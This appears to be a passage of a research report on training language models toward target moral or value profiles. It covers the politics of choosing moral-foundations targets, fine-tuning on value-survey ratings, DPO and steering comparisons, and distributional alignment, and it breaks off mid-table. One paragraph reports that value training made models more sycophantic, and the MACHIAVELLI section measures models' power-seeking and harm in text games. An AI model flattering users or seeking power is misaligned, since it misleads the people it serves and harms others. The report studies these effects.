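The researchers then tested whether the change carried over to questions outside moral foundations theory. They built a vector pointing from authority towards care and gave the steered models a 21-item survey of values by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, plus a single question about political views. If the change carried over, scores for concern for others should rise, scores for tradition and conformity should fall, and answers to the political question should become more liberal.

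On the value survey, 64 of 84 cases changed in the predicted direction, compared with about 42 expected by chance. The cases are not independent, because two of the six outcomes are summary scores that include the other four. The 64 also include tiny changes, such as a rise of 0.001 in one Qwen model's slope for benevolence. Still, all four Llama models and four other models moved as predicted on all six outcomes, which is hard to explain by chance. This is evidence of transfer, though only from one questionnaire to another.

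The results on the political question were much worse. Four of the 14 models became more liberal as predicted, four didn't change measurably, and six became slightly more conservative. The paper suggests that a single question is noisy and that tuning teaches models to avoid taking political positions. The second explanation fits the four models that didn't change, which were all tuned, but not the six that became more conservative, because four of those were base models. A developer who used such a vector to raise care would have to test that particular model to find out whether its politics had also shifted, and in which direction.

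## The political choice in a moral-foundations target

A developer who can change a model's MFQ profile still has to choose a target profile. The choice is partly political, because American liberals and conservatives answer the questionnaire differently, and most targets are closer to one group's answers than to the other's.

### How liberals and conservatives answer

*Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2009) reports four studies in which liberals relied on care and fairness more than on loyalty, authority and purity, while conservatives relied on all five more evenly. The pattern appeared when people rated abstract concerns, judged particular statements and considered taboo trade-offs, and also in the wording of sermons.

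*The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* (Graham, Nosek and Haidt, 2012) gives the average scores of American visitors to a research website. The table combines the two parts of the questionnaire, on a scale from 0 to 5. "Strong" means people chose the most extreme label on a seven-point political scale. The last column is the average of care and fairness minus the average of the other three foundations.

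| | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong liberals | 3.9 | 4.0 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.94 |
| All liberals | 3.8 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.56 |
| All conservatives | 3.2 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 0.22 |
| Strong conservatives | 3.1 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.2 | −0.02 |

The gap gives any profile a rough position on an American political scale, although it isn't a standard MFQ score. It works better for groups than for individuals. Answers within each group had standard deviations of around 0.7 to 1.1 points, so many liberals care more about authority than many conservatives do.

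### Equal weight on every foundation

Giving all five foundations the same score produces a gap of 0, almost exactly that of the strong conservatives, even though it sounds neutral. The website's visitors were not a representative sample, so Graham and colleagues also used a national survey that shared some of the questions. On those questions the gap was 0.72 for liberals and −0.13 for conservatives, so a gap of 0 is again much closer to the conservatives' result.

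Under moral foundations theory, choosing how to weight the foundations in a training target is a political choice. In *When morality opposes justice*, Haidt and Graham (2007) say that, as a first approximation, liberals value virtues based on two foundations and conservatives value virtues based on all five. By their count, justice makes up half of the moral world for liberals and a fifth for conservatives. A developer who weights the five foundations equally therefore gives justice the conservative share.

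Conservatives gain most from a target that gives the five scales equal weight. Liberals could object that three of the scales measure binding concerns, so those concerns get 60 percent of the weight only because of how psychologists divided up morality. The MFQ-2, which scores equality and proportionality separately, would cut that share to half, so a developer could change the target's political balance by switching to the newer edition of the test.

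Some conservatives might not recognise themselves in a flat profile either. *Moral foundations theory, political identity, and the depiction of morality* cites an experiment in which liberals and conservatives made moral judgments while partly distracted, and both groups treated care and fairness as far more important than the binding foundations.

### A national average

A national average at least describes real people. The Norwegian averages from the previous section, converted to the same 0-to-5 scale, have a gap of 0.94. That is close to the midpoint between the liberals and conservatives in the table (0.89), but it is above the average for liberals in the American national survey (0.72). The questionnaires differed, so these comparisons are rough, but a target that is moderate in Norway could look liberal in the United States.

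This target benefits people whose views are near the middle of opinion in the chosen country. Religious and political minorities could object that it builds the majority's outlook into a tool they also use, and users elsewhere could ask why Norwegians, or Americans, should set their model's priorities. A later section considers the further question of whether public opinion has any moral authority.

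The sample matters as much as the country. Of the 2,212 people in the website study, 1,174 called themselves liberal and 500 conservative. Averaging everyone's answers would produce a mostly liberal target that looked like an average of Americans.

### A profile chosen by the developer

Developers could instead choose a profile they are prepared to defend, such as high care and fairness with moderate respect for authority. This gives them control over the profile and lets them explain their choice in public. Anyone who disagrees with the profile can object that a private company has no standing to set the moral priorities of a product used by millions of people. Developers can't answer that objection by citing moral foundations theory, which only describes the moral priorities people have.

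A developer might try to avoid the charge of partisanship by aiming halfway between liberals and conservatives. This works only with measured scores, because people are poor judges of what either side believes. Graham and colleagues asked participants to fill in the MFQ as a typical liberal or a typical conservative would. Participants got the direction of the differences right but greatly exaggerated their size. Across the two comparison samples, the imagined liberals and conservatives differed by an average of 1.41 points. Real liberals and conservatives differed by 0.57, and even real people at the two political extremes differed by only 0.98.

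These errors don't cancel out. The largest were about conservatives' concern for care and fairness, which everyone underestimated, including conservatives. In the website sample, the midpoint between the real groups has a gap of 0.89, while the midpoint between the two imagined partisans has a gap of 0.39. A team that relied on its own impressions would therefore set a target well to the right of the real midpoint while believing it had chosen the midpoint.

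Liberals exaggerated the most, about both their own side and the other. These stereotypes may also explain why prompting a model to be "conservative" can produce a caricature, as Abdulhai and colleagues suspected happened with GPT-3. If the people who wrote the training text described conservatives as inaccurately as these participants did, a model would learn the exaggerated version.

### A profile chosen by the user

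Letting users set their own profile avoids imposing one outlook on everyone. It benefits people whose views differ from the default, such as someone who wants advice that takes family loyalty seriously. Dognin and colleagues took a step toward this by building a system with a separate weight for each foundation.

Some of the objections come from people other than the user. If a father with a high authority score asks how to discipline his teenage daughter, the answer affects her too, and she didn't choose the setting. Others may worry that such a model would confirm what its users already believe. A developer could limit the setting's effect to questions that reasonable people disagree on, but someone would have to decide which questions those are.

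The setting also leaves the developer's original problem unsolved, because the developer still has to choose a default and many users will probably never change it.

### The profile a model already has

A developer who sets no target keeps the moral-foundations profile that earlier training happened to produce. This takes no extra work, and it suits users whose priorities match that profile. Other users can object that nobody chose these priorities or gave a reason for them. A developer who has measured the profile and could change it is also making a choice by releasing the model unchanged.

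Recent measurements suggest that many models' profiles lean liberal. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) tested 21 models from six companies, including versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok released up to early 2025. Instead of using the MFQ, he asked the models to rate 116 short descriptions of wrongdoing from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). In one description, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year.

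On average, the models judged violations of care and fairness more harshly than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and purity less harshly. The largest difference was on loyalty. For almost all the companies, larger and more capable models were further from the human average than smaller ones. If that trend has continued, each new model from a developer who doesn't adjust this profile will be further from public opinion than the last.

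Kirgis calls these results preliminary. He describes the human baseline as a nationally representative sample of American adults, taken from a 2015 paper. But Blumenau and Lauderdale (2023), in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Very Similar Sets of Foundations*, say that the 2015 analysis used 416 responses from a non-representative survey of people aged 18 to 40. The models may therefore have been drifting away from young adults in one survey rather than from Americans in general.

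Kirgis also can't say which stage of training produced the pattern. Models from the same company tended to cluster, which could be an effect of each company's tuning. He suggests that the loyalty result may be a side effect of training for honesty, because loyalty and honesty often conflict. If so, a developer who raised a model's loyalty score to match the public's might make the model more willing to cover for people.

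The MFQ-2 gives a less clearly liberal picture. Aksoy (2024), in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, gave it to four models in eight languages, 100 times per language. These are the scores of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, from 1 to 5:

| | Care | Equality | Proportionality | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, French, Spanish, Russian | 4.64 | 2.59 | 4.00 | 3.67 | 3.59 | 3.47 |
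| Arabic, Chinese, Farsi, Japanese | 4.27 | 3.08 | 3.96 | 3.60 | 3.81 | 3.21 |

Equality had the lowest score in all four models and in both groups of languages. GPT-4o-mini looks liberal on care but conservative on both kinds of fairness, since liberals put more weight on equality and conservatives score higher on proportionality. The instructions told the models to avoid negative sentences about the subject of each question, which may have discouraged low ratings. The models are also old. But the results show that a model can look liberal on one test and mixed on another.

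The profile also depends on the language. Switching from the first group of languages to the second lowered GPT-4o-mini's care score by 0.37 points and raised its authority score by 0.22. In the older data that *One Model, Many Morals* reports, models answering in Chinese scored fairly high on all five foundations, while in English they scored lower on loyalty and authority than on care. The researchers treat these profiles as a rough diagnostic, not as evidence of stable values. If a company doesn't train its model toward a chosen profile, the model may therefore answer Chinese and English users with different moral priorities.

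### Whether the binding foundations are moral

How much weight loyalty, authority and purity deserve depends partly on whether they are moral concerns at all. Haidt and Graham argue that they are, and that liberals often fail to recognise this. On this view, an act can be morally wrong even if it harms nobody and treats nobody unfairly. Defenders of these three "binding foundations" add that they hold families and communities together. Someone who accepts this case would think a model that scores low on them has a narrow view of morality.

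Critics think these scales partly measure less admirable traits. *Mapping the connections between politics and morality* (2013) reports that the binding foundations correlate with the belief that the world is dangerous and with right-wing authoritarianism, a preference for conformity over openness. The individualizing foundations, care and fairness, correlate with attitudes to inequality. People who score high on them tend to score low on social dominance orientation, a preference for some groups to rank above others.

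In *Moral "foundations" as the product of motivated social cognition*, Strupp-Levitsky, Noorbaloochi and colleagues (2020) linked the binding foundations to needs to reduce uncertainty and threat, and the individualizing foundations to empathy. Other research in this tradition has linked binding concerns to hostility towards other groups and support for discrimination. Critics conclude that psychologists shouldn't treat authoritarian preferences as moral just because some people present them that way.

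If the critics are right, a developer who raises a model's loyalty and authority scores could also make it more hostile to outsiders. The developer can easily check this by testing the model for prejudice before and after the change.

The correlations don't settle the moral question. Questionnaires on authoritarianism include questions about obedience and tradition, so some overlap with the authority scale is built in. A concern can also be justified even if its psychological origin is unflattering. For example, someone may value loyalty out of fear and still be right to value it. And if a link to political attitudes disqualified the binding foundations, the link between care and egalitarian politics would disqualify care too. Critics can reply that empathy is a better basis for morality than fear. They may well be right, but they would have to defend that claim with an ethical argument,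 because questionnaire data can't establish it.

### Which comes first, morals or politics

Moral foundations theory holds that moral intuitions help to produce political views. If so, intuitions should be at least as stable as political views and should predict later changes in them. Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith (2019) tested this in *Ideology Justifies Morality*, using three surveys from two countries that questioned the same people more than once. They found that political attitudes were stable, and found some evidence that these attitudes predicted MFQ scores better than MFQ scores predicted them. Penn State's *Political affiliation may help drive and shape person's morals* puts the difference at a factor of two or three.

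Hatemi and colleagues tested for measurement error and found no support for it as an explanation of their finding. A defender of the theory could suspect such error because random noise makes MFQ scores vary between surveys and predict less well, even if the underlying intuitions are stable. Hatemi also warns that prediction doesn't prove causation, so the finding is a serious problem for the theory but doesn't show that politics causes moral judgments.

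A person's MFQ profile may be largely a by-product of their political identity. If so, training a model towards a conservative profile could mean teaching it to sound like a conservative, with the moral concerns added as justification. But people's psychology may not carry over to models. When researchers steered 14 models from authority towards care, as the previous section described, only four became more liberal.

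### Agreement about concrete cases

Blumenau and Lauderdale offer the most useful criticism for anyone choosing a target. They argue that the MFQ exaggerates political differences because it asks people to theorise about their own morality. People also have to imagine their own example for an item about "respect for authority", so one person may picture a child being rude to a parent and another a soldier disobeying an order.

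They showed British and American respondents pairs drawn from 74 specific violations and asked which was worse. They then ran a similar experiment in the United States with the MFQ's 30 items. The table shows how closely the left's ranking matched the right's, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Material | Correlation between left and right |
|---|---|
| Concrete violations, UK | 0.94 |
| Concrete violations, US | 0.91 |
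| MFQ items, US | 0.35 |

Even self-described strong liberals and strong conservatives in the United States largely agreed about the concrete violations, with a correlation of 0.82. On purity, where the MFQ shows one of the widest political divides, Blumenau and Lauderdale found no relationship with ideology.

Some of this agreement comes from the choice of material. The violations ranged from trivial to very serious, and nearly everyone ranks a serious wrong above a trivial one, which raises the correlation. The MFQ items were much closer in importance, so small differences of opinion could reorder them. The 0.35 estimate is also imprecise, with a plausible range from about −0.07 to 0.69. The 2015 paper that introduced the violations did find a strong link between purity judgments and ideology, although in the smaller and younger sample mentioned above.

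The difference between 0.91 and 0.35 is still large enough to matter for training. A developer who uses the MFQ as a target trains on the material that divides left and right most. Using people's judgments of concrete violations would avoid much of the political choice, because the two sides would mostly supply the same labels. It would also be closer to how people use a model, since they usually ask it to judge a situation rather than rate abstract principles.

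These results also suggest that a user who fills in the MFQ to personalise a model may get one that is more partisan than the user's own judgments of particular cases. The "liberal slant" that Kirgis found may be misnamed in places. He used violations from the same collection, and if liberals and conservatives judge purity violations about equally harshly, a model that judges them leniently doesn't resemble either group.

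### Whether scores mean the same thing everywhere

Comparing groups by their MFQ scores is valid only if people with the same level of concern get the same score whichever group they belong to, a property psychologists call measurement invariance. Aksoy cites several studies in which the original questionnaire's five-part structure wasn't consistent across societies. If the authority items work differently in Cairo and Chicago, a difference between the two cities' average scores may reflect the questions more than the people, and a model trained to reproduce it would learn an artefact of the questionnaire.

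The MFQ-2, which has entirely new items, was meant to fix this, and Aksoy reports that its developers demonstrated measurement invariance. That makes the MFQ-2 a better choice for setting national targets. Measurement invariance doesn't show that the questionnaire works the same way in a language model as in a person, which researchers would have to establish separately.

### What governments and developers ask for

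In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first is truth-seeking, which includes accuracy and openness about uncertainty. The second is ideological neutrality, which means developers should not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them. In December 2025 the White House budget office issued guidance on writing these principles into contracts.

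The order doesn't mention moral foundations, but its wording bears on the choice of target. A profile set by the user seems to fit the exception, while one set by the developer is riskier, especially if it is secret. Leaving a liberal-leaning profile alone may be the safest course under a rule against deliberate bias, because the developer can say that nobody intended it. A company that retrained the same model towards the national average would be deliberately choosing the model's values, even if the result were closer to public opinion.

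OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a test of political bias in language models. OpenAI's, from October 2025, uses about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded with different political slants. A grading model then checks the answers for problems, such as the tested model presenting political opinions as its own or covering only one side. Anthropic's, from November 2025, gives a model pairs of matching requests from opposing political sides and compares the quality of the answers within each pair.

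Neither the order nor either company's test uses the MFQ, the Defining Issues Test or any other moral-psychology test. The companies' tests measure how a model treats people who disagree, not what it says it values. A model with a strongly liberal profile could write equally good essays for and against gun control, and one that matched the national average on every foundation could write a much better essay for one side. A developer who trains on an MFQ profile would therefore need to run tests of this kind before and after training to check whether the model still treats both sides fairly.

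## Fine-tuning on value-survey ratings

A target profile matters only if training on questionnaire answers changes what a model does outside the questionnaire. Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Survey-to-Behavior* by fine-tuning models on ratings of survey-style statements and then asking them to judge real disputes. They wrote new items based on Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, so their results apply only indirectly to the MFQ or the DIT. A 2026 revision of the paper added several checks.

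### Schwartz's ten values

Schwartz's theory describes ten values that people in all cultures recognise but rank differently. The values form a circle in which neighbours are compatible and opposites conflict (Yehudai, Rozen and Gera, 2026, *Teaching Values to Machines*). Benevolence (care for people close to you) and universalism (concern for everyone, and for nature) are opposite power and achievement. Self-direction and stimulation, which favour independence and novelty, are opposite tradition, conformity and security. The tenth value, hedonism, lies between achievement and stimulation.

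Psychologists often measure these values with the Portrait Values Questionnaire, in which respondents read descriptions of people and rate how similar they are to each one. Not all of the values are moral in the ordinary sense. People have no duty to seek excitement, for example. But some overlap with the moral foundations. Benevolence is close to care, and conformity and tradition are close to authority.

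### From statements to training examples

Nie and colleagues started with a finer list of 20 values, divided into sub-values such as being creative or being honest. A language model wrote ten first-person statements for each sub-value, and the final set had 594 statements. The researchers made about 16,000 prompts by putting these statements into differently worded survey questions. Each question asked how much the statement motivates the respondent's actions, from 1 (hardly ever) to 6 (consistently).

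They then recorded each model's own ratings, taking its most common answer to each statement across the different wordings. To lower a value such as benevolence, they changed the rating of every benevolence statement to 1 and left the other ratings as they were. They then fine-tuned a copy of the model to give the edited set of ratings. Each target answer was a single digit, with no reasoning or advice.

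The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Falcon3 7B. In the first version of the paper, the researchers lowered each of the 20 values separately. In the revision, they merged the 20 values into Schwartz's ten. The results below come from the revision unless stated otherwise.

Training a model on thousands of single-digit answers could change its behaviour whatever the digits are. Nie and colleagues therefore trained a control copy of each model on its own unchanged ratings, so that any difference from the control would come from the lowered value.

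The first version of the paper describes the training data as "scientifically validated". Schwartz's theory has been validated, but the statements are new and a language model wrote them. The trained profiles are also unusual by the theory's standards. Someone who cares nothing for benevolence would normally put more weight on power and achievement, but the training keeps those ratings unchanged.

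### Held-out statements

The easiest test used statements that the researchers had kept out of training. Ratings for the lowered value fell by an average of 2.26 points in Falcon, 2.39 in Llama and 2.56 in Qwen. Ratings for the other values changed by 0.18 to 0.56 points. The models had therefore learned something more general than a rating for each training statement, although the same language model had written both sets of statements in the same style.

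The training did little damage to general ability. Average scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test, fell by 1.3 to 2.3 percentage points.

### Reddit disputes

The second test used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one post, someone who recently got out of debt refuses to lend a friend a large sum. A person who values financial security highly is probably more likely to side with the poster than a person who cares little about it.

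OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled each post with the post's central value and the predicted verdicts of people strongly and weakly committed to that value. Two paid annotators checked 290 of the labels and rated their reasonableness from 1 to 5. The average rating was 4.1 for the choice of value and 4.4 for the predicted verdicts.

The researchers then measured the probability that a model gave to each of three verdicts: the poster was in the wrong, the poster was not, or neutral. Their index, called Probability Gain, is:

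G = ΔP(weak) − ΔP(strong) + ½ ΔP(third)

Here Δ means the change after training, "weak" and "strong" are the verdicts expected from people with a weak or strong commitment to the value, and "third" is the remaining verdict. Suppose lowering a value cuts the probability of the strong verdict from 60 to 55 percent and raises the probability of the weak verdict from 30 to 35 percent. The gain is 5 + 5 = 10 points, although only 5 points of probability moved from one verdict to the other. The index also doesn't measure how many verdicts changed.

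The table gives the results for the seven values with more than 31 posts. The averages include all ten.

| Lowered value | Posts | Fall in ratings across the three models | Falcon gain | Llama gain | Qwen gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 500 | 1.8 to 3.0 | 12.5 | 25.6 | 8.7 |
| Security | 500 | 2.8 to 3.1 | 10.6 | 12.4 | 60.7 |
| Universalism | 500 | 2.7 to 3.3 | 3.6 | 8.2 | 14.6 |
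| Benevolence | 500 | 2.6 to 3.6 | 3.5 | 9.0 | 14.0 |
| Conformity | 500 | 1.9 to 3.1 | −3.6 | −2.4 | −3.0 |
| Power | 243 | 1.5 to 1.9 | −0.9 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| Achievement | 95 | 2.6 to 3.3 | 13.7 | 19.2 | 39.6 |
| Average, weighted by posts | 2,902 | 2.3 to 2.6 | 5.0 | 10.5 | 18.3 |

For four of the five values with 500 posts, judgments shifted in the intended direction in all three models, by statistically significant amounts. This is good evidence of transfer, because the models had learned to rate short statements with digits but were tested on their verdicts on long stories.

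Security accounts for more than half of Qwen's average gain. If security were excluded, the average gain would be about 9.5 points for Qwen and about 10.2 for Llama, so Qwen would no longer be the most responsive model. The size of the fall in ratings did not reliably predict the change in judgments. In Qwen, benevolence ratings fell further than security ratings, but judgments about benevolence moved less than a quarter as far as judgments about security.

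Qwen's security result needs another check. If a strong commitment to security usually favours the poster, as it does in the loan dispute, then any training that made Qwen harsher on posters would appear to weaken its commitment to security. Even when the researchers trained Qwen to rate security higher, its verdicts moved slightly towards those expected from a weak commitment. Running the same posts through copies of Qwen trained to rate other values lower would show how much of the shift is specific to security.

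### Text adventures

The third test was MACHIAVELLI, a collection of 134 text adventures in which the model chooses actions from a list and scores points for reaching goals. The benchmark also records power-seeking and harm to other characters.

In the first version of the paper, Nie and colleagues changed several values at once. One profile set both finer power values to 1 and adjusted three others. Compared with the control, it reduced Qwen's power-seeking by about 20 percent and the harm Qwen did by about 47 percent. Falcon barely changed under any profile. The researchers designed another profile, which raised power and achievement, to maximize the game score, but it lowered Llama's score and made Llama seek more power.

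In the revised version, lowering achievement lowered game scores, as expected, while lowering power had mixed effects.

The achievement result may have nothing to do with values. The game's instructions are to complete "target achievements" and to choose each action by replying with a single number. A model trained to answer 1 to statements about achievement might therefore pick action 1 more often and play worse. The control copy can't rule this out, because its training didn't link the number 1 to achievement in the same way. Labelling the actions with letters would remove the problem. The Reddit test is stronger evidence because its answers are verdicts rather than numbers.

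### Why conformity didn't transfer

The most instructive failure was conformity, where training lowered ratings by 1.9 to 3.1 points but moved judgments slightly the wrong way in all three models. A developer who looked only at the survey would have thought the training had worked. Under a stricter version of the index, which gives no credit for the third verdict, Falcon showed a small gain of 1.7 points, but the other two models still didn't move as intended.

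The first version of the paper attributes this to the content of the statements. Many of the conformity statements were about superficial politeness, such as saying please and thank you. GPT-4o had applied the conformity label more broadly, to posts about family obligations and personal boundaries, so a model could learn to give manners less weight without changing its judgments about those disputes. The dependability statements described keeping promises and supporting friends, which many of the disputes were about.

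The revision tests another explanation, the wording of the statements. Conformity statements tend to describe restraint, such as following rules, showing respect or avoiding trouble, while statements about other values more often describe something the speaker sets out to do. Nie and colleagues had a language model rewrite the conformity statements as actions, and training on the new versions did shift judgments in the intended direction. They also rewrote active statements for other values in a passive form, like "X is important to me", and this weakened the transfer.

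Together, the two results make a fairly strong case that the way items are written affects how much a model's judgments change, even when it learns the same rating for the same value. But the rewriting may have changed the items' meaning as well as their grammar. The language model that rewrote them was told to avoid deference and compliance, which are a large part of what conformity means. In an invented example, "I defer to my grandparents' wishes" might become "I set aside time each week to help my grandparents". The second statement is more active, but it is also closer to benevolence, which transferred well from the start. The researchers could check for this by asking people to sort the rewritten statements by value without seeing the original labels.

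The results for security also fit the explanation poorly. The researchers' list of restraint words includes "safe", "secure", "stability" and "protect", yet judgments about security shifted in every model. Perhaps the security statements contained enough action to offset this, or perhaps restraint is only part of the problem.

### What this could mean for authority and loyalty

Nie and colleagues didn't train on the MFQ, so applying their findings to it is an inference. The authority scale is the most likely to have the same problem as conformity, because it asks about respect, obedience and tradition, and all three ideas appear on the list of restraint words. "Help", "care" and "support" are on the list of action words. Training on all five foundations might therefore change a model's judgments about care more than its judgments about authority, even if both scores reached their targets.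 A developer who wanted a politically balanced model could end up with one that had balanced scores but still judged disputes mostly by care and fairness.

Transfer is harder to predict for loyalty. In the first version of the paper, lowering dependability, which includes loyalty to friends, shifted all three models' judgments in the intended direction. Items about standing by a friend might therefore transfer well. But the MFQ also includes items about loyalty to groups, and the Reddit posts contain little evidence about group loyalty.

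The MFQ's format could weaken transfer for every foundation, because few of its relevance or agreement items describe what the respondent does. Rewriting the items as actions would give a developer better training data, but the rewritten test would be unvalidated, since the evidence that the MFQ measures moral concerns in people comes from the published wording.

### Raising a value

Strengthening a value, which developers will usually want to do, worked less well. When Nie and colleagues trained models to give higher ratings, the models' judgments moved towards the strong-commitment verdict by an average of only 0.6 points in Falcon, 3.6 in Llama and 2.1 in Qwen. In Qwen, raising universalism moved judgments about 2.5 points away from that verdict.

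The new ratings give the model little to learn, mainly because most of its ratings started high. A rating of 5 can fall by four points but rise by only one. This ceiling might matter less for authority or loyalty if the model starts with low scores on them. For values such as benevolence, a developer would need harder items that models with moderate and strong benevolence would answer differently.

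### Preference training and steering

Nie and colleagues compared their method with direct preference optimization (DPO). For DPO, they paired each value statement with one expressing the opposite outlook and trained the model to prefer the opposite statement when they wanted to lower that value. They also tried adding steering vectors at two places in the network. The table shows the average gain on the Reddit posts.

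| Method | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on ratings | 5.0 | 10.5 | 18.3 |
| DPO on pairs of statements | 1.2 | −3.5 | 0.3 |
| Steering the attention output | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Steering the whole layer's output | −0.8 | 0.9 | −0.3 |

The researchers chose the layer where steering changed survey answers most and used the same layer for the Reddit test, where the vectors hardly changed the verdicts. The vectors in *Tracing Moral Foundations* might have done no better on disputes like these, since that study tested transfer only to other survey questions.

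The poor result for DPO may be due more to the training material than to the method. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, also used DPO, but trained on pieces of advice instead of survey statements. To get target profiles, they gave the Portrait Values Questionnaire to 959 Americans and picked 152 profiles that differed as much as possible.

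For each request, the system multiplies the user's score on each value by that value's relevance to the request, then uses the two values with the highest products. Suppose a woman asks whether to take a better job far from her sick father. Her scores, relative to her own average, are 1.2 for benevolence, 0.4 for security and −0.8 for achievement. If the relevance is 1 for benevolence, 0.5 for security and 1 for achievement, the products are 1.2 for benevolence, 0.2 for security and −0.8 for achievement. The system would base its advice on benevolence and security and give achievement a low priority.

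DPO combined with a prompt naming the selected values matched users' profiles best. It did better than a prompt containing the user's whole profile, so choosing the relevant values helped. Self-enhancement values, such as power and achievement, were the hardest to steer. The training examples and test scenarios came from the same collection of 1,501 generated dilemmas, so the model had to generalise less than one trained on survey statements and tested on Reddit material. Still, the study suggests that it is sensible to use the questionnaire to set the target and examples of advice to train the model to reach it.

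A prompting experiment by Yehudai and colleagues fits this idea. They gave models either a short description of a person who holds a certain value or a completed questionnaire from such a person. They then compared how values were linked to other answers, such as choices about charity, in the models and in people. The average correlation with the human pattern was 0.59 with the description and 0.42 with the questionnaire alone. The models were apparently worse at inferring how someone would act from their ratings than from a plain description of their values. The experiment measured behaviour only through questionnaire answers, and a later section considers cases in which a persona changes a model's answers but not its actions.

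### When training is needed

A developer may be able to move a model's value scores without changing its weights. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts, step-by-step reasoning, supervised fine-tuning and DPO on ten values in two small models. Supervised fine-tuning moved the scores further than DPO in 19 of the 20 cases, which agrees with Nie and colleagues' ranking. But a prompt moved most values far enough to pass the researchers' threshold, and they recommend training only for values that simpler methods don't move enough, such as power in both models.

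These recommendations did not hold up well on a second dataset. In 14 of 20 cases, the recommended method was the cheapest one that worked, but this was true in only one of the five cases where the recommendation was to train. A prompt was enough in 17 of the 20 cases, so always recommending a prompt would have been more accurate. The DPO results from the two tests are identical to three decimal places, which suggests that this part of the second test was not independent.

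Training is also less flexible than prompting. *Model vs. User* (2026) points out that fine-tuning towards a value profile fixes the profile at training time, which is a problem if users have different values. BaseAlign, an earlier method that trains a model towards a target between −1 and 1 for each Schwartz value, has the same limit. The targets could come from existing data instead of a developer's preferences. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) derived targets from about 16,000 human preference pairs, and they closely matched those BaseAlign's designers had set by hand.

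### Side effects

Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, doubt that Schwartz's items suit chat models, because the items presuppose someone with coherent preferences about the world and many of the values are hard to express in a conversation. They chose 15 traits that can appear in a reply, such as empathy, honesty and curiosity, and built training sets from existing preference data. Each set contained pairs of answers in which only one expressed the target trait, and they used DPO to train the model to prefer that answer.

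Training on one trait also changed others, usually related ones but sometimes contrasting ones. Training on positive traits made the models respond more safely to harmful requests. But training on any trait made their language more human-like, and the models became more validating and sycophantic. Training a model to be more honest could therefore also make it more likely to flatter users.

Nie and colleagues' survey could easily miss changes like these because it measures the model's ratings for other values, which the training data had taught the model to keep the same.

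## Training a model to reproduce a population's spread of answers

The training described so far gives a model one correct rating for each statement, or one profile to move towards. A developer could instead train a model to give each answer as often as people do, which researchers call distributional alignment. They have tried it mainly on opinion surveys, where it has worked fairly well for single questions. It has worked much less well for whole questionnaires, because a model can match the spread of human answers to each question and still combine answers in ways that no real group does.

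### Measuring the distance between two spreads

For each question x, let P(y | x) be the share of people who give answer y, and let Q(y | x) be the probability that the model gives it. The goal, as Jo defines it in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026), is to make the distance between Q and P as small as possible. Training usually does this by minimising the cross-entropy:

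L = −Σ P(y | x) log Q(y | x)

The sum runs over the answer options. The loss is high when many people choose options to which the model assigns low probability, and it is lowest when Q equals P. Developers can read Q directly from the model's probabilities for the option letters or digits, so they don't need to sample thousands of answers.

Cross-entropy ignores the order of the options. If people answer 5, a model loses as much by putting its probability on 4 as by putting it on 1. Researchers therefore usually report results as a Wasserstein distance, which counts how much probability would have to move and how far. For options one point apart, it is:

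W = Σ |F_P(i) − F_Q(i)|

Here F(i) is the share of answers at or below option i. Take a town split evenly between 1 and 5, like the country in the first section's example, and another town where everyone answers 3. On a scale from 1 to 5, the distances are:

| Model | Distance from the split town | Distance from the town that agrees on 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Answers 1 or 5, equally often | 0 | 2 |
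| Picks all five options equally often | 0.8 | 1.2 |

A model that always gives the same answer is 2 points away from the split town, whichever answer it gives, while a model that guesses at random is much closer.

Rewarding each answer separately can't produce the right spread. If the reward for an answer were the share of people who give it, the model would get the highest reward by always giving the most common answer. The training signal has to be computed from the model's probabilities or from many answers taken together.

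### Too little variation before training

Before training on survey answers, chat-tuned models are often further from human answers than random guessing is. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, tested Llama-2-7B on about 500 American opinion questions. The chat version put most of its probability on one answer letter, and its average Wasserstein distance from the human answers was 0.308. Giving every option equal probability would have scored 0.178, and the base version, without chat tuning, scored 0.173.

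Giving a model a persona can reduce the variation in its answers. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, asked Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, 193 questions from the World Values Survey, 500 times each. Its answers varied less than those of real respondents. When a prompt told it to answer as a member of a group, such as Germans or older people, its answers varied even less, and it gave the same answer to some questions almost every time.

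There is less evidence about moral questionnaires because researchers often discard the spread of answers when they score them. Abdulhai and colleagues kept only GPT-3's most common answer to each MFQ question, and Andersen and Dichas kept only an average. The Phi-3 results don't measure variation on the MFQ, but they make low variation likely because the World Values Survey includes questions about ethical values.

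### Training on opinion surveys

Suh and colleagues built a training set of 3,229 questions from the American Trends Panel, a series of surveys run by the Pew Research Center. Each question came with the answers of 22 groups, such as Southerners, Republicans and people who hadn't finished high school. The prompt named a group, and the model learned to predict that group's spread of answers. The training loss was the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the group's actual spread to the predicted one. This equals the cross-entropy minus the entropy of the group's answers, which training can't change.

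These are the distances on the 500 questions mentioned above, which the researchers had kept out of training:

| Base model | Best prompt without training | After training |
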